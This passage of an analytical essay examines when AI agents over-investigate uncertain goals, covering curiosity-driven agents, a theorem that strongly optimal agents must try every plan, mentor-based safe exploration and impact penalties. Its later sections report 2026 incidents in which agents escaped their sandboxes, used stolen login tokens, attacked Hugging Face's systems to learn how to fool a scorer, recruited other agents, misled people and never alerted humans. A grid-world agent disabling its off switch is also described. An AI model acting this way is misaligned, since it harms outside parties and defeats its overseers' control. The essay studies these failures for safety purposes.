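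With the care system's starting probabilities, a perfect test would yield 1 bit if the answer were reported satisfaction (50%), 1.74 bits if it were the brain state (30%) and 2.32 bits if it were smiling (20%), for an average of 1.49 bits. The same information had a value of 2.5 when the system was choosing among four options, and no value when it was choosing between better meals and fewer visits. The information gain is 1.49 bits in both cases because its formula doesn't include options or utilities.

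The number of people the answer would help makes no difference either. In the earlier example with two equally likely hypotheses, an agent that cared about the residents ran the harmful test only when more than 500 units were at stake. An agent that cared only about information would prefer the test even in a home with one resident, or if it had no decisions to make, because the perfect test yields 1 bit, while asking a question and getting an answer that is right 90% of the time yields 0.53 bits. If it asked first, it would still be missing 0.47 bits, so it would run the test anyway.

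### Learning enough and learning everything

Finding out what one word refers to takes far less information than learning everything about the world. Suppose the care system is also unsure about 1,000 independent facts about the residents' bodies, each as likely to be true as false. It needs 1.49 bits on average to find out what "happiness" refers to, but it would need over 1,001 bits to find out everything. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) discusses this difference under the heading "The Curse of Curiosity". Designers can instead give the agent a *learning target*, something narrower than the whole environment, but they have to choose a suitable one before the agent starts, which may be difficult.

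*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives a limit on how much reward an agent with a learning target loses while it learns:

loss ≤ √(bits in the target × sum of the information ratios) + loss from acting on the target

The information ratio at each step is the square of the reward the agent expects to sacrifice, divided by the information it gains about its target. If the ratios are the same, the first term is one tenth as large for a 10-bit target as for a 1,000-bit target. Targets can be very small if the agent will settle for a good option instead of the best one. If each option independently has a one-in-ten chance of being good enough, the agent needs fewer than five bits to identify one that is, even if there are a million options. Identifying the best of the million could take about 20 bits.

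An agent that wants information for its own sake has no reason to accept such a target. Even an agent with a target might accept a loss that teaches it nothing at the time to learn more later. For example, the care system could move a resident to an isolated ward long before it ran any test on her.

*Specific curiosity* is directed at a particular thing and ends when the agent finds it. Ady (2022), in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, built an agent with this kind of curiosity and placed it in a simple grid. The agent headed for the target of its curiosity, but over time it also came to prefer the places that made it curious. A care system of this kind would stop testing a resident once it had its answer, but it might learn to seek out residents who raised new questions.

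### An agent whose only goal is knowledge

Laurent Orseau designed an agent whose only goal is to learn. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes it as needing no teacher and trying to explore its world entirely. Most learning agents have to divide their time between collecting reward and looking for better sources of it. This agent doesn't face that trade-off, because it achieves its goal by exploring.

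In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explained to Luke Muehlhauser that the first version could mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. Suppose a screen shows the result of a fair coin toss every second. An agent that looks for observations it can't predict gets one bit of surprise from every toss. But if all its hypotheses give heads a 50% chance, no toss changes the hypotheses' probabilities, and the information gain is zero.

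In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) corrected the flaw by having the agent maximize expected information gain. They showed that the new agent does not treat noise as information and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Other researchers deal with noise by rewarding *learning progress*. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes this as rewarding an agent for how fast its prediction errors shrink, instead of for the errors themselves.

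Orseau also pointed out that curiosity has an advantage as a goal, because an agent can't fake knowledge. An agent that wanted knowledge would gain nothing from the paper trick in Cohen's thought experiment, because it would already know what it had written on the paper. Orseau thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property. A curious care system would therefore have no reason to overwrite the residents' satisfaction scores. But it would have a reason to experiment on the residents, because the results would be new to it.

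The 2013 agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it would have nothing more to learn. This doesn't necessarily protect people, because a resident's death would not trap the agent as long as there were other residents to study. The agent could no longer ask her questions, but dissecting her might teach it a great deal.

The agent's interest in any one kind of test would at least decline. Suppose a test either works or fails, and the agent initially considers every success rate equally likely. The first trial gives it an average of 0.28 bits of information about that rate. After 98 trials, half of them successful, the next gives it only about 0.007. The agent would probably have moved on to other experiments by then, but it would not have come to prefer leaving people alone, because nothing in its goal favours that.

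### The proposal to make AI maximally curious

In July 2023, Musk presented his plan for xAI, an AI company whose purpose was to understand the universe. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". His main reason was that humanity is much more interesting than its absence, so an AI trying to understand the universe would want to keep humans around, just as it would find Earth more interesting than Mars.

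He also gave two reasons for not programming morality into an AI directly. Someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and he worried that an AI with a detailed idea of good behaviour could easily flip to the opposite, which people call the Waluigi effect. He said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, and called curiosity the best thing he could come up with.

Orseau's work gives the plan some support that Musk did not mention. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't tamper with its own goal, and it avoids cutting itself off from things it could still learn. If it killed everyone, it would lose a source of information it might not be able to replace.

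Scott Alexander replied a few days later in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He expressed "deep affection" for the plan but thought it would not work, and would be bad if it did. He observed that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually come to harm as a result. An AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. Researchers have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to testing how long rats swim before they drown.

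Alexander also doubted that a curious AI would need to leave society intact, since it could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations. He predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy their bodies as inconvenient, and study the copies until it lost interest in them. If he is right, humans are replaceable as a source of information, because the copies would preserve it.

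His other objection is that engineers would make an AI curious through reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. An AI that uncovered Mayan cities and sent probes to Neptune's moons might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which it could achieve by emptying the solar system. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because children would complicate matters. A third might prefer random noise to humans because noise is more complex. The concept of "curiosity" can therefore splinter, just as "happiness" can.

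A correct version of the 2013 agent would avoid at least some of these outcomes. It has no interest in noise. Orseau also said that a knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to making its world predictable by jumping into a trap where every observation is the same, and an empty solar system would be similar to such a trap. But the engineers would have to train exactly that goal into a system, and Alexander doubts they can. Even a perfect copy of the agent would have no objection to dissecting people.

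Yudkowsky and Nate Soares criticized Musk's plan in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and return to it in an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. Like Alexander, they argue that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact desire. As evidence, they cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after being instructed not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims. This episode shows how hard it is to control a model's behaviour with instructions, but it is weak evidence about curiosity, which the instructions did not mention.

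Their second argument is that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. This depends on the AI being powerful enough to replace people with something more efficient. A weaker AI might need people to run its power stations and laboratories, which would give it a reason to keep them alive.

Musk's argument gives a curious AI a reason to preserve humanity but not to preserve any particular person, and the latter matters more for over-investigation. He could be right that humanity would survive even if the AI dissected a few thousand people, since more than 99.9999% of humanity would survive if it left everyone else alone.

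Alexander would prefer an AI that follows orders. If Musk told such an AI to be maximally curious and it began cutting people open, he could tell it to stop, whereas an AI with curiosity as its only goal would have no reason to obey. Alexander also found little evidence for the Waluigi effect. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler, and he had never seen this turn the model into a Nazi. If the effect were real, he added, it would threaten Musk's plan too, since a curious AI could flip into one that preferred boring moon rocks to people.

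Musk was still making the same case in early 2026. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* reports a widely shared video in which he says that his intuition "suggests that maximally curious AI is the safest AI". He repeated that humans are more interesting than gas, dust and asteroids. Later in the year, he told Tablet Magazine that AI should also have American values such as freedom of action and freedom of thought. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes him acknowledging that "those values are not worldwide". He now seems willing to choose whose values an AI should have, which he wanted to avoid in 2023. This could matter to anyone the AI studied, because an AI that valued people's freedom of action would have a reason not to experiment on them by force. Musk's remarks don't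 establish how xAI trains its models.

### Agents that must try everything

An agent that explores only to find more reward, with no curiosity drive, can still explore dangerously. It could try every possible experiment if its designers insisted that it never permanently miss an opportunity. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved this for a broad class of agents in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

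Their agents act in steps, and after each step they get an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. They may give less weight to rewards further in the future. The *value* of an agent's policy is the weighted average of the rewards it can expect from then on, so it also lies between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if

V\*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1

in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. V(h) is the value of the agent's policy after the history *h*, and V\*(h) is the value of the best policy from that point on. With two levers that pay out two thirds and one third of the time, for example, the agent must become ever more certain to pull the better one.

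The requirement compares the agent's performance with the best it can still achieve, not the best it could have achieved from the beginning. An agent that falls into an inescapable pit counts as optimal from then on, because no other agent could get out either. Cohen and his co-authors therefore consider the requirement weak, yet it is still enough to doom an agent.

Much research on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that environments are *ergodic*, meaning that a suitable policy can get the agent from any state to any other with probability 1, so every mistake is reversible. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents arranging a child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. A care home isn't ergodic, because no policy can restore a resident after a dissection.

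The theorem also needs the *No Heaven* assumption, under which no course of action in the actual environment can bring the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may still get a perfect reward now and then, but it can never secure nearly perfect rewards forever. The assumption is necessary because an agent that had found such a heaven could stop exploring.

Under these conditions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible as long as some recognizable situation keeps coming up in which the agent could follow a plan of fixed length with at least some fixed chance of causing the event. The paper's title comes from applying the theorem to the agent's own destruction. Either something destroys the agent, or the agent loses the ability to destroy itself. For an advanced agent in the real world, losing that ability would mean losing much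 of its ability to act.

The proof uses worlds that the agent can't rule out. Suppose the agent dissects three people and never dissects another, although it keeps having the opportunity. Consider a second world that is exactly like the actual one until the fourth dissection, after which every reward is perfect forever. A computer program could describe this world, so the guarantee has to hold there too. The agent behaves the same way in both worlds, since only a fourth dissection would reveal any difference. In the second world, it could always raise its value to 1 by dissecting one more person, but by the No Heaven assumption its value stays below 1 by some margin. It therefore never becomes optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.

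The same reasoning applies whether the agent has stopped after three dissections or three million, and induction extends it to plans with many steps. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore repeat every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If a plan has at least a 1% chance of causing some event each time, the chance that the event still hasn't happened after 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and it approaches zero with further attempts.

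Punishing the agent would not help. Even if it got no reward for a year after each dissection, there would still be a possible world in which the next dissection led to perfect rewards. As a child, one of the authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He thought flying was unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something wonderful.

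Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents whose performance approaches the optimum only on average over time. For these agents, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

### What the theorem implies for dissection

The theorem covers any event definable in terms of the agent's actions, observations and rewards. Cohen and colleagues found "the agent is destroyed" difficult to define this way, and suggested relying on a human judge. The event consists of all the histories that would make a particular person at a computer terminal answer "yes", with a probability above 90%, when asked whether it had happened. Designers could define "a person is dissected", which may seem just as vague, in the same way, as long as the history contained enough information for the person to tell.

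With that definition, a strongly asymptotically optimal care system in a world without a heaven will either dissect somebody or lose the opportunity. Cohen and colleagues do not discuss this application, but it follows directly from their result. The system might lose the opportunity without dissecting anyone, either because the engineers lock it in a room where it can only display text or because it destroys itself first. The theorem also applies to good events, so the system will also either cure a resident of Parkinson's disease or lose the opportunity to do so.

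The theorem also doesn't indicate how long any of this would take. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) had already described an agent with the required guarantee, called Inq. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information, so it explores less and less as it learns. An agent can explore less and less often and still explore infinitely many times. If it explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, it explores about 14 times in the first million steps and about 21 times in the first billion. An agent like this could care for people for a very long time before it tried anything dreadful.

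The most important limit is that few agents need such a guarantee. An ordinary Bayesian agent, which maximizes expected reward given its beliefs, can decide that further exploration isn't worth it. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action either never gives a reward, or gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% probability that the second action never gives a reward and a 25% probability that it does so immediately, and spreads the remaining 25% over later dates. Each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before.

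At the beginning, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875, which is better than 0.5. Suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it never pays has then risen to 102/103, or about 99%. Another attempt is worth at most

(102 ÷ 103) × 0.45 + (1 ÷ 103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

so the agent gives up. It may be giving up too soon, and if so it will never find out. Cohen and colleagues regard this as reasonable behaviour for an agent in a dangerous world.

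A Bayesian care system could give up on dissection for the same reason, but it could still choose to run an invasive test when much depended on the answer. The theorem is therefore a reason for designers not to require a guarantee of eventual optimality, but it does not show that an agent without the guarantee is safe.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Researchers in *safe exploration* look for ways an agent can learn about a dangerous environment without doing irreversible damage. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. The mentor might be a human or an older system that people already trust. It doesn't have to be especially good at the task, but people must be able to trust it not to do what they are worried about. For surgery, Cohen and colleagues recommend a surgeon as the mentor.

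Mentee starts with a prior over possible environments and another over the policies its mentor might be following. At each step, it works out how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy if the mentor takes over for one step, two steps, three steps and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Longer periods count for less, with one-step periods contributing at most 1/2 to the probability, two-step periods 1/6 and three-step periods 1/12. The rest of the time, Mentee chooses the actions that maximize its expected reward.

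If Mentee doesn't become more and more far-sighted over time, it has two guarantees:

- The probability that it hands over control goes to zero.
- In the long run, the value of its policy is at least as high as the value of the mentor's.

The first holds because Mentee's priors contain only a finite amount of uncertainty. If it kept expecting to learn a substantial amount from the mentor, it would keep handing over control and eventually learn more than that finite amount, which is impossible. The second holds because Mentee eventually predicts accurately what would happen if it followed the mentor, so it would detect that it was doing worse than the mentor. It may also do better than the mentor, unlike an agent that only imitates.

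Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps and reward dispensers. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.75. An agent that entered a trap could not escape and lost 30 units of reward at every later step. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, so an agent that wandered through five unfamiliar squares had at most about a one-in-three chance of avoiding them all. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

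The comparison included Inq and two other agents that are asymptotically optimal on average. One of these, BayesExp, explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough. The other uses Thompson sampling: it picks an environment at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. All the agents, including Mentee, planned six steps ahead. Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent explored until they fell into traps. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than any of these three agents or its mentor. It handed over control in 6.7% of its steps (±2.5 percentage points). Other random seeds gave similar results.

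The experiment was favourable to Mentee in some ways. The mentor knew where every trap was, whereas no nurse or surgeon knows every danger, and it was easy to outperform because it did not try to collect rewards. The traps also hurt the agent itself. In a care home, an invasive test would hurt the residents, and the system would lose reward only if its designers had arranged this.

A care system with a nurse as its mentor could learn a lot about happiness without hurting anyone. The nurse would ask residents how they felt, change the menu and invite their families. She would not paralyse a resident's face, so the system might never find out whether "happiness" refers to smiling or to reporting satisfaction. The residents might accept this, even though the system would have no guarantee of doing better than the nurse.

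Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee's exploration is safe but its pursuit of reward may not be, because it could generalize badly from what it has learned and do something disastrous. Their definition of Mentee also creates a problem that they do not discuss. When Mentee is not handing over control, it acts as an ordinary Bayesian agent. In their example with two actions, such an agent tries the uncertain one first because it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up. Mentee could run an invasive test for the same reason. The mentor takes over the exploration that Mentee does purely to learn, but Mentee can still experiment on its own whenever it expects the result to increase its total reward.

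## What present AI systems do when their goal is unclear

The care system in the earlier examples learned "happy" from a few thousand records, so it could easily mistake smiling for happiness. Most AI agents in 2026 are built on language models, which learn to predict huge amounts of human writing before anyone gives them a task. That writing includes medical descriptions of the stiff faces that Parkinson's disease causes, and novels in which miserable people smile. A language model in charge of the care home wouldn't need to paralyse anyone's face to learn that people's smiles don't always match how happy they are. It might have so little doubt about what words like "human" and "happiness" refer to that it would have almost nothing to investigate.

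The earlier worked example shows how much this objection could matter. In it, a perfect test that did harm worth 50 was worth running once the stakes, N, exceeded 50 divided by the agent's remaining doubt. At 10% doubt, the threshold was 500. If reading had already reduced the doubt to 0.1%, the threshold would be 50,000. With one unit at stake per resident, a system running a few homes would then leave its residents alone, but one running every home in a large country might not.

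### Ordinary cases and unfamiliar ones

In cases that people have often written about, a model gets most of its confidence from reading. Armstrong's recent work is about less familiar cases. He thinks language models lack a human ability he calls strong generalisation, which lets people act sensibly in new situations without losing track of what they are trying to do. When people apply a value to a new situation, they notice that it is unlike earlier ones, pick out the concepts that matter in it, and weigh those concepts to reach a verdict. Armstrong thinks models are good at the weighing, because they can draw on the whole philosophical literature, but bad at the first two steps.

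Armstrong's example is the story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. He gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 a version that described the creature as small, pale and stupid without using the word "chicken". The model's reply mentioned the resemblance to the story, but it described the creature as clearly human and recommended using a chicken instead, without considering that the creature might already be one.

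A single informal prompt is weak evidence. One commenter objected that Diogenes's audience could see the bird, while the model had only a few words describing it, and that many human readers would probably have made the same mistake. But an AI system in a care home would also depend on descriptions. If staff described a resident with advanced dementia only as "unresponsive", the system might underestimate how much she could suffer.

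A model that settles on a wrong referent without noticing is not over-investigating, because it doesn't doubt what its concept refers to. If Armstrong is right about present models, they are more likely to make this mistake than to experiment on people to find the right referent. A system can over-investigate only if it can tell when its concept has splintered. Armstrong admits that the evidence about models' abilities is hard to interpret, because people can cite the same results to argue that the models are steadily improving or that engineers are only patching one failure after another.

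A system that notices its goal is unclear may only need to ask a harmless question. Armstrong and his colleagues demonstrated this with the game in which agents learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. Their algorithm, ACE, explores levels where the coin has moved and finds that the original rewards fit two goals. It can then pursue both, or show a person two pictures and ask which one deserves the reward. They scored each agent by how far it outperformed one that moved and jumped to the right at random. The agent that pursued both goals scored twice as high as the standard agent, and the agent that asked scored more than four times as high.

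A commenter argued that any AI capable of doing science would handle this case easily, by trying each goal or asking someone. But trying each goal would have taught the agent nothing in this experiment, because it received no reward information in the new levels. Asking worked because there were only two candidates and a picture could show the difference. The care system couldn't use pictures to ask someone whether happiness is a brain state or a satisfied report.

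### Knowing a concept without being motivated by it

A model can also understand a concept perfectly and still not act on it. Armstrong points out that people gain nothing if an AI works out the values they would have wanted it to have but pursues different ones. Developers usually train a language model on text first, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. The second stage can change what the model tries to do while leaving its knowledge of human concepts intact.

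Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that an AI will keep concepts such as "human". Armstrong notes that an AI whose only goal is prediction could drop that concept and model people as atoms. An AI that is supposed to protect humans has to keep some concept of a human, even if that concept no longer helps it predict anything.

An agent that doesn't care about human welfare has no reason to investigate exactly what "human" refers to. If training has made it care about completing tasks, it has a reason to find out what counts as completing them. It may also give little weight to harm it does along the way, even though it could describe that harm accurately if asked.

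### Agents with missing information

OpenAI has described several cases from May 2026 in which agents lacked something they needed. In one training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files but had no internet access to open them. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried, unsuccessfully, to break into an internal service to get online. Four days later, an agent that needed a protein database file left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day, another agent that needed the file searched public sources and then used a stranger's exposed login token to look for it.

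These agents searched their surroundings, and there is no record of any of them telling a person that the task couldn't be done. OpenAI chose these cases afterwards because they helped explain a later incident, so the cases don't show how often agents behave this way. The agents seem to have known what they were supposed to produce and lacked only the means to produce it. Agents can therefore probe further than their designers would accept even when the goal is clear.

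### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each exercise, the agent's task is to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Some escaped and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

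OpenAI invited three outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Over six days at the company, they studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models wrote before acting. They presented their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks started using an unauthorised message board, and within hours they had found a way to produce the correct flag for any exercise without solving it. They held back from submitting it because the instructions warned that an agent would fail if it used any approach other than the specified weakness. They had also concluded from the benchmark's published paper that a scorer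 would read their transcripts to check. OpenAI had not set up that check, so any of them could have got a perfect score by submitting the flag.

The agents therefore didn't know whether success required only the right flag or also a record that appeared to show an honest solution. Submitting the flag would have been an easy way to find out, but an agent stopped running once it submitted, so it would never see the result. Some agents got around this by arranging for the scoring process to trigger a message to the others on the message board after their own runs had ended. One of these messages revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

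Such experiments could ruin the experimenter's own task, so some agents tried to recruit others that had little of their budget left, or that had already seen the flag improperly and expected to fail. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it had nothing to lose, while the information would save hundreds. The care system had similar reasons to favor the invasive test in the care home, since the answer would help many people and the system could choose the subjects whose loss it counted least. In these experiments, the subjects were other AI agents, which agreed to take part, sometimes under pressure.

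At least one agent planned to test a way of tampering with the scoring, then deleted the experiment minutes before submitting because it estimated that the method would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might spoil its own submission in more than 20%. This is close to an explicit calculation of the value of information, although the only downside the agent considered was the risk to its own score.

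Agents were much less careful about harm to outsiders. On 11 July, after one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, hundreds of others dropped what they were doing and joined in. About 1,200 agents used the message board during the period METR studied, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These agents understood "authorised" well enough to know that they weren't, but that understanding did not restrain them.

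### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might contain clues. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents wanted this information so they could trick the scorer or tamper with it.

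The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Getting access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Finding a solution to their task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
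| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Early accounts emphasised the second reason. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. This is consistent with the table, since at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two reasons. When the AI model picked a main reason for each agent, it chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of them and getting solutions or records for about 30%.

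METR notes that these two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want records of other runs for what they revealed about scoring. The investigators also didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself powered about 5% of the agents involved, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. But besides the percentages, their conclusion rests on the fact that many of the agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to expect a legitimate solution to steal.

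Forty-four agents joined the attack partly because the opportunity was there, which might suggest a curiosity drive. One of the main coordinators reasoned that even logs of failed attempts could contain something new. But it also expected the logs to help other agents, so it seems to have valued the information at least partly for its use.

### Learned reward hacking and other explanations

The attack may have come more from habits the models learned in training than from doubt about what counted as success. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. OpenAI calls it a common problem in training and evaluation, and says that persistence, though useful, can make misaligned behaviour worse. The internal research model behind about 95% of the agents had been trained during a period when agents could use an earlier message board and get unintended internet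 access. If this helped them complete tasks, training may have rewarded them for it.

The cases from May support this explanation, because those agents tried to get around restrictions before anyone worried about an ExploitGym scorer. Instructions from other agents may also have contributed. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the message board. METR could not settle this because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate or review serious incidents like this one, including the agents' motives and where those came from.

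Reward hacking and doubt about the scorer could both have contributed. A habit of seeking high scores would explain why the agents wanted to cheat, while doubt about the scorer would explain why they did days of research after they had the flag. If OpenAI had told them that the scorer checked only the flag, they would probably have submitted it and had much less reason to break into Hugging Face. This might have prevented the attack even if the agents were still willing to cheat.

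An experimenter could test this by giving the same model the same impossible tasks, telling some agents exactly how the scorer works and leaving the others unsure. Uncertainty would be an important part of the explanation if only the unsure agents attacked outside systems, but learned habits would be a better explanation if both groups did so equally often. METR couldn't run experiments on the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

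The incident partly resembles Cohen's thought experiment, in which an agent tests what its reward depends on and then tries to control it. The ExploitGym agents similarly investigated the scorer so that they could fool it. But these were evaluation runs, so a passing score may not have brought the agents any reward. The behaviour also fits Turner's view that reward shapes an agent's habits without becoming something the agent wants.

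It is less clear whether the agents were over-investigating. They gathered information in ways that did more harm than their designers would have accepted. But they were investigating a scoring program, and they already knew what the designers wanted because they had been instructed to use the specified weakness. A care system in the same position would know it was supposed to make residents happy, but would break into the inspectors' files to learn how they graded the home.

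Russell would want an uncertain agent to check with people, and these agents didn't do that either. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human to the cheating or hacking, but none alerted anyone. One agent noted that there was no user to notify, and METR found no sign that agents looked for another way to report the problem. This isn't a fair test of Russell's proposal, because nobody had designed these agents to be unsure about human preferences.

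METR's report contains no sign that the agents doubted what "human" or "harm" refers to, or that they experimented on people. A few agents did try to mislead people. One submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a description that made it look harmless, and another chose a particular stolen login token for a dataset request because its account looked more likely to be approved. A third considered using someone else's email account to ask a researcher for access to a private dataset, but asked the message board first. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (deceiving people to get access), and the third agent dropped it. The agent that vetoed it had found the first way into Hugging Face's systems, so it may have learned a stronger rule against deceiving people than against breaking into computers. One exchange can't show how well such a rule would hold if deceiving someone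 were the only way to get the answer.

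## Limits on what an agent may do to find out

Uncertainty and deference may not stop an agent from running invasive tests, so designers might also limit its investigations directly. The earlier worked example can be used to compare such limits. With N at stake, the hedge yielded 0.6N, asking people yielded 0.9N, and the perfect test yielded N minus 50 for the harm it did. An agent with no limits therefore ran the test when N was greater than 500.

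### Charging the agent for its impact

Designers could subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when it changes the world too much. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give two examples of what such a penalty should do. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, since the detour takes only a little longer. An agent told to make an omelette should still break the eggs. In their method the agent maximizes

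task reward − β × d

where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, such as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing, and β is the weight of the penalty. Their own measure, *relative reachability*, counts the states that the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

|S| is the number of possible states, and R(x; s) is how easily the agent could get from x to s, on a scale from 0 to 1. Breaking the vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach.

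*Attainable utility preservation* generalizes this measure. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent some auxiliary goals besides its task and penalize it for changing how well it could achieve them:

reward = task reward − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(nothing)

Qᵢ(action) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal *i* after taking the action, and Qᵢ(nothing) is the most it could expect after doing nothing for one step. The penalty applies to increases as well as decreases. Otherwise, an agent about to be shut down could prevent the shutdown without penalty, because staying on would only increase what it could achieve. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*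 (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later showed that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in larger environments.

Suppose the care system has two auxiliary goals and could achieve 10 on each by doing nothing. An invasive test would reduce one of these to 6. The change is 4 out of 20, or 0.2, so with λ at 1,000 the penalty is 200. The test is now worth N − 250 to the agent, and the agent prefers it to asking once N exceeds 2,500 instead of 500. A system responsible for 5,000 residents would still run the test. This follows from what designers want in the omelette case, where a large enough benefit should outweigh the penalty.

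A larger λ would move the threshold further, but it would also block useful actions. In the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero. With λ above 1, the agent never reached the goal. Designers could instead make λ proportional to N. At λ = 0.5N, a test with a measured impact of 0.2 incurs a penalty of 0.1N, which cancels the test's whole advantage over asking, whatever the scale. However, the measured impact may fall as N grows, because a system that runs thousands of homes probably loses a much smaller share of what it can achieve when it harms one resident. If that share shrinks as fast as N grows, the penalty is again constant.

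Both measures also concern what the agent can still bring about, which is different from how people fare. If a painful test leaves no lasting trace, the agent can still reach every state it could reach before, so a measure that counts only irreversible changes adds nothing and the threshold stays at 500. Under relative reachability with equal weights, later deaths can also add less to the penalty than earlier ones. In an invented world where each of 40 residents is either alive or dead and nothing else ever changes, the first dissection puts half of all possible states out of reach, because that resident is alive in half of them. The second removes another quarter and the third an eighth, so dissecting the other 39 residents together adds slightly less to the total penalty than dissecting the first.

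The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant has a reason to stop customers from eating, because an eaten dish can't be restored. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back afterwards. A care system with this baseline might save a resident from pneumonia and then dissect her to reduce its measured impact, because she would have died without its help. Krakovna's and Turner's groups both avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

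That comparison can miss delayed harm. In one of the grid worlds, the agent had two steps in which to disable its off switch. Disabling it at the first step changed the auxiliary value by only 1, because an agent that waited could still disable it at the second. Compared with being shut down, the change would have been 250. An agent that learned its auxiliary values by trial and error disabled the switch. The remedy is to compare predictions several steps ahead, but for a slow-acting drug this works only if the agent can predict what the drug will do.

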